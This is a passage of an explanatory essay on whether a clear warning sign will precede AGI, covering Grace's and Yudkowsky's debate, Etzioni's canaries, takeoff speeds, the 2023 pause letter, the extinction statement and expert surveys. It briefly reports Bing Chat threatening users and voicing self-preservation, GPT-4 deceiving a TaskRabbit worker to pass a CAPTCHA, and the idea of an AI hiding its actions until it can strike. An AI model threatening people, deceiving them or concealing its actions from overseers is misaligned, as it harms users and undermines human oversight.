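She found other explanations more convincing. An alarm is evidence that does not depend on anybody's judgement, so a nervous person can point to it instead of defending their claim to smell smoke. She compared this to a hypochondriac using a pulse oximeter. An alarm can also give people a reason to leave other than fear, such as unbearable noise or the prospect of trouble with the university police. She thought authority explained much of what happens in schools and dormitories, because an official wrote the evacuation rule long before the alarm and nobody suspects that official of panicking. Some people may also leave because it is the norm, or because they said beforehand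 that they would.

Her best guess, simpler than any of these, was that fire alarms mostly help by alerting people to a fire they had not noticed, often because they were asleep. She admitted that the fire statistics she remembered did not fit this guess well, and that she could no longer find most of them.

Nearly all of these mechanisms can work partially. A survey result or a startling demonstration can make worry slightly easier to defend without changing everybody's mind at once. The mechanisms also depend on people having built something in advance. Grace therefore thought Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging that there was danger.

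### Concern without an alarm

If alarms of Yudkowsky's kind are rare, people must respond to most dangers without them. Grace gave several examples. The nearest thing to an alarm about the ozone layer was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but a smaller group of worried people had prompted the investigation. The report backed the theory that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and it seems to have led several countries to ban those chemicals. In genetics, a few scientists became uneasy about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread and led to the Asilomar conference in 1975, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Climate change and Covid-19 both led to a great deal of caution without universal agreement. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which the whole world noticed at once, did not make the right response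 obvious. Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

One LessWrong commenter replied that Yudkowsky would agree that natural alarms are rare. The commenter saw their rarity as the problem, because societies respond badly without an alarm, and cited Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming as examples. Grace's cases show that people can respond without an alarm, but she chose them from memory, and they don't show how often people respond in time. Ozone and recombinant DNA also had narrow remedies, since governments could ban particular chemicals and biologists could postpone particular experiments.

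In Grace's own model, concern about a possible fire escalates gradually. Someone casually asks whether anybody else can smell something, another person sniffs and says yes, perhaps, and a third goes to look. Each remark lets the speaker see how the others react, and if they don't dismiss the worry, the next person can voice it a little more strongly. Anyone who walks out risks some of their reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving less embarrassing for everybody else.

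The process can also stall. Suppose ten people are in a room. One will leave whatever the others do, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will leave once nine have gone. All ten end up outside. But if the person who was waiting for one departure waits for two instead, only the first person leaves, even though the group is almost as worried as before. Social scientists call the rapid version of this process a preference cascade, in which each person who voices a hidden view makes it safer for the next to do so. Grace's model works only if someone is ready to act next at every step.

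Grace was not sure that fear of looking frightened was what kept people from leaving. It is also hard to be the first to dance at a party or to wear a cape in the street, and neither has anything to do with cowardice. In an earlier experiment, Latané and Darley had found that people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure when they thought others could hear it too, even though the others could not see what they did. Grace suggested that walking out may be awkward because it amounts to asking the group to follow. To test this, she imagined saying "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". The announcement should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they dislike making a bid for leadership. She thought it would make leaving easier.

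She also did not assume that groups are always too calm. Three people who see the same smoke have more information than one, and some of the lone students may have been overreacting. Plenty of people also broadcast fears that have little evidence behind them, often because their own political side approves. She thought that once a worry has supporters and opponents, expressing it makes a person look more like a member of one camp than a coward, so the waiting-room experiment is no longer a good model.

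She listed sixteen remedies. Some concern how people behave, such as being willing to go first and responding to other people's fears with curiosity instead of laughter. It should also help to discuss a danger in pairs or small groups before raising it in a large one, and to survey experts so that a worried person has something to cite. The more ambitious remedies concern institutions. A company could employ the equivalent of a fire warden, with authority to halt an AI project. Regulators could write rules early, before caution becomes embarrassing. Researchers could also build an alarm by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and persuading the relevant authorities to commit to a response. One of the first readers of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong had suggested something similar.

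Despite the length of her critique, Grace agreed with Yudkowsky that being around others makes people too relaxed about at least some dangers, and that each person should correct for this. She also suspected that society would act on AI too late. They disagreed about what to do without an alarm. Yudkowsky told people to act now, because they would otherwise wait forever. Grace answered that someone whose honest best guess was to do nothing should not rush into AI safety work just because no alarm would ring, but should keep reading the evidence and correct for the bias toward complacency in groups. Her answer does not affect Yudkowsky's argument about the alien spaceship, which was a reason to start early whether or not there would be an alarm.

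The two models make different forecasts for a year like 2023, when AI improved quickly and eminent scientists said publicly that it frightened them. Yudkowsky had already allowed that more respected people might speak up. On his model, their warnings are more smoke rather than a fire alarm: other experts go on objecting, people who act on the danger still risk ridicule, and institutions respond badly. On Grace's model, the first speakers make it less risky for more cautious people to follow. Ridicule should fade over several years, and some policies should appear even while experts disagree about dates. She would also expect the worried and the unworried to form entrenched camps. Because both models are consistent with a burst of warnings, the evidence that would distinguish them is whether speaking up stays low-risk afterwards and whether the response keeps growing.

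### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had tried to name warning signs in advance in "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", a February 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. He thought that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from unemployment and biased algorithms. But he had also tired of speculative argument and wanted a question that evidence could settle, as he explained that October in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground because bad air killed them first.

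Etzioni's list of four advances left out games. He regarded AlphaGo's win as a triumph for the engineers who had framed the problem, and noted that the program's successor had not broadened in scope much since 2017. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person, because a machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence.

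| Canary | What Etzioni asked for in 2020 | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing its own learning problems | A program decides what to learn, gathers and labels the data, and sets its own measure of success | Partly met: AI agents do a growing share of AI research, including designing and running experiments |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations | Largely met: driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, within set areas |
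| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues across a wide range of cases | Partly met: AI does well on many diagnostic tests, but treats patients alone only within narrow limits |
| A limited Turing test | A substantive conversation on a rich topic with an assistant such as Alexa | Met by the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 |

He considered the first of these the most interesting because people still did everything in machine learning except the last step, finding patterns in data. He thought that saying machines learn overstated their part in the work.

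For the limited Turing test, he told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. His question was a version of a Winograd schema, the type of pronoun puzzle that a panellist had named at Yudkowsky's conference. Commenters on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, disagreed about how much such puzzles show. One noted that the language model GPT-2 had raised the score from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people. Another said that a machine that survived an expert's questioning would be much more impressive than a human-level score, since developers can tune a program to a fixed type of puzzle.

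The reply accepted most of the canaries but rejected the conclusion Etzioni drew from them. He had written that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The reply agreed that human-level AI would be close once machines could frame their own learning problems or do a doctor's job, and for that reason called for preparation to begin earlier. Etzioni's conclusion depends on the interval between a canary's collapse and AGI, which he did not estimate. If that interval is two years and the safety work takes ten, the work would have to begin eight years before the collapse, even if the canary is perfectly reliable.

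Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, argued that self-driving cars and AI doctors must be safe enough for the public before anyone deploys them, so AI might have the ability for some time before either warning sign appeared. On the other hand, developers would have to solve some limited safety problems before either sign could appear.

GPT-3, a much larger language model than GPT-2, came out between the article and the Stanford HAI interview. Etzioni found its fluency remarkable but said that the canaries had not fallen, and he compared the excitement about it to the excitement over a 1950s program that could prove theorems in logic. He said he would begin a true Turing test by giving the machine the SAT, the American university entrance exam, including its essay questions. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, which by then no longer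 had an essay.

No agreed alarm followed when AI reached the milestones proposed as canaries. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed them all, and few people took any of them as the sign. The page's own hypothetical example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but experts still did not agree that AGI was near.

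This fits Yudkowsky's argument that a success also changes people's view of how hard the task was. Etzioni's list also had practical weaknesses. He called it illustrative, did not say how anyone would certify that a milestone had been met, and asked nobody to commit to a response. Driverless cars then arrived one city at a time, so no single date clearly marked that milestone. *Artificial Canaries*, published in 2021, proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts name milestones, then work together to diagram which advances would lead to which others. A milestone makes a better warning if it opens the way to many others. The method can improve the choice of signs, but people outside the exercise would still have to accept them.

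### Gradual takeoff and the missing signs

Whether many signs will be visible before AGI depends partly on the speed of takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defined the gradual view in terms economists could check. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent annual growth, which people would notice.

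Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse AGI would still be enormously useful, and people would pay for it. AI should therefore transform the economy before anyone has the most powerful kind. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception. He expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out".

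Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 2021, five days after Grace published her essay, and he and Christiano argued for about two hours that night in a chat reproduced in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has forerunners but denied that they must have proportionate effects. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that an AI might strike if it could hide everything it was doing, but would keep quiet if it could hide only 95 percent. He expected regulation to hold back weaker systems too. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little while approval took years.

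Yudkowsky's sharpest example was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The two rates differ by a fifth of one percent, and an observer who saw only the reactor's output would get little warning of the change. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. He mainly expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

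Christiano thought self-improvement would be visible well before it became explosive. Mediocre coding assistants would give way to better ones, until AI had doubled the productivity of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He expected spending on automating research to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and investment eventually to reach trillions. Yudkowsky said that the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, though the next day he allowed that an existing gold rush might turn out to lead toward AGI.

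Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet and failed. Both could imagine coding tools stagnating or improving a great deal, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted wild events at the end but nothing distinctive beforehand. A bet on the fast view could pay out only once the world was ending. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's position as a forecast, but it is also a problem for anyone expecting an agreed sign, because two people who had thought about takeoff for years and wanted to settle the matter could not name an early observation that would decide between their views.

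### Does the prediction need a fast takeoff?

An agreed sign requires that something visible happens and that people agree on what it means. Its probability is therefore

*P*(agreed sign) = *P*(visible signs) × *P*(agreement, given visible signs).

As an invented example, suppose visible signs have a 90 percent chance of appearing in a gradual takeoff and a 20 percent chance in a fast one. If visible signs have a 10 percent chance of producing agreement, the chance of an agreed sign is 9 percent in a gradual takeoff and 2 percent in a fast one, so Yudkowsky's prediction would probably hold either way. If they have an 80 percent chance of producing agreement, those figures rise to 72 and 16 percent, and the prediction would probably hold only in a fast takeoff. Takeoff speed therefore matters most to people who already believe that clear evidence brings agreement.

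Yudkowsky did not believe Christiano's prediction that everyone would be freaking out, and pointed to Covid-19. He wrote that the world was in some sense freaking out about the pandemic, yet regulators moved at their usual leisurely pace, and rich countries that had their vaccines stopped scrambling to build more factories. He added that this was not an argument about takeoff speed. The two also discussed what it would mean for things to "feel crazy" a few years before the end. Yudkowsky pictured many people looking around nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, but unable to say so because of public opinion. They would be reacting like the people in the smoke-filled room, at a time when the warning signs were already visible.

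Some of his claims depend more on takeoff speed than others. The idea that the world will look much as it does now until very near the end relies on a fast takeoff, and Grace singled it out as the part she found confusing. A gradual takeoff would also weaken the forecast that timelines will stay unclear, since there would be trends to extrapolate. The claims about lasting disagreement, fear of looking foolish and incompetent institutions concern people's reactions, and they could hold at any speed. A slow takeoff might even make them more likely to hold, because each advance would be small enough to explain away and people would have time to get used to the last one.

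A fast takeoff is a bigger problem for Grace's model, because her escalation needs months or years in which people can test one another's reactions, recruit allies and write rules. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would end before the escalation got far. A gradual takeoff would allow enough time, but people might not use it well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* describes a world that is already very strange before the real danger begins, and concludes that this is more likely to end well overall, though not clearly safer.

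In 2020, people working on AI safety argued about whether the Covid-19 pandemic was a fair trial run for AI. Governments had earlier outbreaks such as SARS to learn from and plain warnings by February, yet many countries let a month pass without stocking up on protective equipment or tests. Articles were still comparing the disease to flu in March. Some objected that a crisis unfolding over weeks is more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. Others answered that governments had had years since SARS to prepare, as they would in a slow takeoff, and had prepared badly. Agreement that Covid-19 was dangerous came within weeks of those articles, much faster than anyone has managed for AI, but by then it was killing large numbers of people.

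## November 2022 to May 2023: chatbots, the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to find an early observation to bet on. Few people outside the field had used a language model before. ChatGPT let anyone with a browser ask one for an essay, a recipe or computer code, and about a million people signed up in the first week.

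Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Within two weeks, Bing Chat had threatened several users. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably put its own survival before his. It told Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then deleted the message. It also declared love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations had confused the chatbot and limited them to five exchanges.

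Bing Chat could not carry out its threats. Some people took them as proof that a large company would release an AI it could not control. Others thought the program was only imitating the menacing computers in the science fiction it had learned from. Both could be right, but the second explanation made the threats easy to dismiss, like the smoke in Yudkowsky's essay.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company reported the model's exam results and described a test in which it got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight.

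### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and made public a week later, asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

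The letter called for the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not call for withdrawing existing products or stopping other AI research.

The pause letter gave no date for AGI, and used the term only once, to introduce a passage from OpenAI. It asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it did not mention extinction or define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested limiting the amount of computation in a training run. It assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, but did not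 say when.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names at the start, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some accounts from that spring give more than 50,000, which may include names the institute never verified. When the letter leaked early, pranksters added false signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

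Very few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so most of the 1,800 chief executives were asking other companies to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers, did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent, as Grace had done in her essay, but many of the biologists at Asilomar were agreeing to limit experiments they did themselves.

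### Yudkowsky's reply in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter either. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause was better than nothing and that he respected those who had asked for it, but that the letter understated the danger. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought making such an AI safe could take thirty years, and that people would not get a second try.

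He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he denied that he had called for nuclear strikes, and explained that he meant countries should enforce the ban even against a nuclear power that might retaliate. He also said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

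Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers thought they were heading for catastrophe, and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. This is pluralistic ignorance, as in the smoke-filled room. But he also wrote that they carried on because each believed the others would continue without them.

Making it socially acceptable to worry would not solve that second problem. In the waiting-room calculation, a person who walks out avoids the whole expected loss, *pL*, but a company that stops alone may reduce the risk only slightly, because its rivals continue. It may therefore have little reason to stop even if *q* is zero and nobody would think it foolish.

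People who warned about AGI could still look foolish. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone would die, and people in the room laughed, though partly at the reporter's delivery. Thousands of people were signing a milder warning that same week. Yudkowsky took some hope from friends who told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, said maybe we should not build AGI.

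### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring, and the New York Times reported his departure on 1 May. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that made modern AI possible. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He said he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there, and that he left so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. This was a social pressure against speaking up, but it had more to do with loyalty to an employer than with fear of looking panicky.

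He had once thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to the German broadcaster DW. In May 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his views, according to Fortune (2023), and thought machines were already very close to human intelligence.

He has given two reasons. The first was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said this had always been one of his criteria for whether a machine really understood. But Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, a year before he spoke out, so the jokes alone were apparently not enough to make him do so.

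His second reason came from thinking that spring about how to make computing use less energy by working more like the brain. Hinton recalled at a panel held by CBMM, an MIT centre for research on intelligence, that he had realised digital networks might already be better than brains, because people can make many identical copies of them. If a thousand copies of a network each read a different book, engineers can combine the changes that each book made and give them to every copy, because the copies have the same connections. No two brains have the same connections, so people must pass on what they know much more slowly, in sentences. Hinton also thought that digital networks packed more knowledge into fewer connections. He concluded that they were probably a better form of intelligence, which had never evolved because it needed too much energy.

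Bengio's views began to change with ChatGPT. He told TIME that his reaction to it was "visceral" and that he spent the winter and much of the spring adjusting to how quickly AI might surpass people. On 5 April he said he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, but that progress had sped up unexpectedly. Matuschak quotes this remark in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*.

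That August, Bengio (2023) explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had not worried sooner. For most of his career, his results had seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about harmful uses of them. He now considered that short-sighted, and thought he had paid too little attention to the chance of losing control of superhuman AI. Later that month he told TIME how hard it was to realise that work he had believed would be good for humanity might be catastrophic. This suggests a third explanation for silence, besides embarrassment and an honest misreading of other people's calm. Researchers may avoid a conclusion because it would make their life's work look harmful, even when no one else is there to influence them.

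Yudkowsky's third condition was that leading scientists would believe AGI was near once an AI impressed them in conversation, by which point it would probably already be an AGI. The first part fits Hinton and Bengio, because a chatbot and an explained joke helped to change their minds. But few people considered PaLM or ChatGPT an AGI, so the scientists were impressed earlier than he had predicted. Hinton's argument about copying knowledge fits none of the three conditions, because Yudkowsky had not allowed for a theoretical argument from somebody who knew how the systems worked.

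Bengio and Hinton both estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. Bengio, who had previously estimated decades to centuries, had 90 percent confidence in his new range, while Hinton gave his without much confidence. Their estimates are close to the "perhaps fifteen years" that sober people tentatively suggest in the scenario Yudkowsky imagined and called implausibly specific.

### The extinction statement

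On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had said in an interview earlier that year that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the scientists who signed included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the lead researchers behind AlphaGo and the GPT models. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The center confirmed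 each name by email or personal contact. Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI models.

The sentence did not mention AGI. It contained no policy proposal, no request that any company stop anything, and no estimate of how likely extinction was. People who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 90 percent could both sign, since even a 1 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million. Its brevity made it easier to sign than the pause letter, particularly for company heads who did not intend to pause.

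The statement was also meant to make private worry public. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the center wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it hoped to overcome this obstacle. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports his claim that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were so worried. Hendrycks was describing pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of names is a sensible remedy because everyone can read it and knows that others are reading it too. Anyone who raised the subject afterwards could point to Hinton's signature instead of defending a private fear.

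### What the signatories believed

A public list makes it common knowledge that people signed, but not why. The best evidence about their reasons comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two MIT students wrote for a class and that WIRED reported on in August. The students emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

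Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Many were more concerned about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies, and all thought AI companies were moving too fast.

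They had signed the letter mainly to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is the permission Yudkowsky said people lacked. Reiner admitted that nobody could tell whether companies had slowed down as a result. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to be first to deliver AGI would let researchers get in the way.

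The sample was small, and about three quarters of the people emailed did not reply. Those who did may have been unusually keen to explain that they were not doomsayers. Still, Struckman and Kupiec had approached the early signatories who gave the letter its credibility, and the people they quoted approved what they wrote. The 31,810 signatures should not all be counted as support for the view that AI might kill everyone.

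The extinction statement left less room for this kind of disagreement but did not remove it. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed it and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote on 1 June that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear weapons, risks he considered worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to that word and concluded he should learn not to sign group statements.

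Schneier also endorsed a reply by the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan and by Lazar, whom Bing Chat had threatened in February. The three believed most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. This was a guess, since they had not surveyed the signatories, but nothing in the statement contradicted it. Schneier expected to see new dangers from AI coming long before they arrived, which is closer to Christiano's view of takeoff than to Yudkowsky's.

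Schneier is one of hundreds of signatories, and Hinton and Bengio plainly meant what they signed. The two documents show that many eminent people were willing to express concern about AI publicly, but not that they agreed on what the danger was or when it would come.

### Dissent

LeCun thought the extinction statement was premature. He said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of threats to humanity, largely because it did not exist, and that nobody could work out how to make it safe without first having a design for an AI even as clever as a dog. In June he told the BBC that trying to do so was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. LeCun headed a research group, and Yudkowsky had predicted that people in that position would keep making this kind of argument, but not that the heads of three rival laboratories would sign a warning of extinction.

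The jet engine comparison depends on whether AI engineers can learn from their failures, as jet designers did after early crashes. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, thought it was possible that people would "only have one shot" at getting AI right, and Yudkowsky was sure of it. LeCun's advice to wait for a design is reasonable if early failures are survivable. Otherwise, some of the safety work has to come before the design is finished, however hard that is.

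Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team, wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a June letter to his newsletter's readers, that he respected some of the scientists who had signed but struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter rejecting what it called the "nightmare scenario" of robot overlords. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS had earlier called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

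Other critics thought the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the pause letter even though its first footnote cited a well-known paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She agreed that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a digital mind, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports. After the extinction statement, in a tweet quoted by the journalism review CJR, she accused "AI bros" of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

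An editorial in Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

The suspicion of self-interest is fair for people who were selling AI. Musk, for example, signed the pause letter and had launched his own AI company by July. The suspicion fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because Hinton had quit his job at Google and both had to admit that their life's work might be dangerous. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio pointed out that he had spoken before about discrimination and the concentration of power, and wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

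The Future of Life Institute replied that people could worry about both present and future harms, and Hendrycks said much the same. This is a good defence of the pause letter, because audits, legal liability and labels for AI-generated content would help with fraud and bias whether or not AGI was near. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also shared the critics' worries. It is a weaker defence of the extinction statement, which named no measures that could address both kinds of harm.

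Ng and Hinton met in June to talk over their disagreement. Afterwards they said publicly that AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists largely had on climate change.

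## What surveys found experts and the public believed, 2016 to 2024

An open letter shows only what its signatories are willing to say publicly. The best evidence of what the rest of their field believes comes from AI Impacts, the forecasting group where Katja Grace works. It asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 (a few months before ChatGPT), and in October 2023 (less than five months after the extinction statement).

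### Three surveys of AI researchers

The first survey, which Yudkowsky cited in his essay, went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from the same two conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The third survey went to authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 for a reply (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Where *Thousands of AI Authors* compared the two groups, authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the whole sample, so widening the sample probably had little effect on the results.

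The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and her colleagues call this high-level machine intelligence. It is a stricter standard than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
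| 10% chance that machines can do every task better | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job better | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers had clearly noticed a change, but they still did not agree on what it meant.

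The published dates make the field look more united than it was. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year *t* in which

(*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n* = 0.5,

where *F*₁(*t*) is the chance the first researcher gives to machines reaching the standard by then, and so on for all *n* researchers. Nobody has to think the odds are even for this to happen. If five researchers are 90 percent sure that machines will get there by 2047 and five are 90 percent sure that they won't, the average is 50 percent. The result also depends on choices by the analysts, since both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

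Individual forecasts varied widely in every survey. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, so experience had not brought the forecasts closer together. The 2023 average is more precise than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample rather than to closer agreement among the forecasts.

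These results support claim 1, that no sign short of AGI will convince everybody, and claim 5, that timelines will stay unclear after each breakthrough. If researchers had taken GPT-4 as a sign that AGI was near, they would hardly have put a 50% chance of AGI 24 years away, even allowing for the strict definition. Hinton and Bengio expected AGI much sooner than their field did, since both gave a range of 5 to 20 years, which ended in 2043. But the survey only measured opinion in October 2023, and both claims also cover the time from then until AGI.

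### The gap between tasks and jobs

The gap between the date for every task and the date for every job, which Grace and colleagues call "full automation of labor", was 77 years in 2016. It persisted in later surveys, at 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

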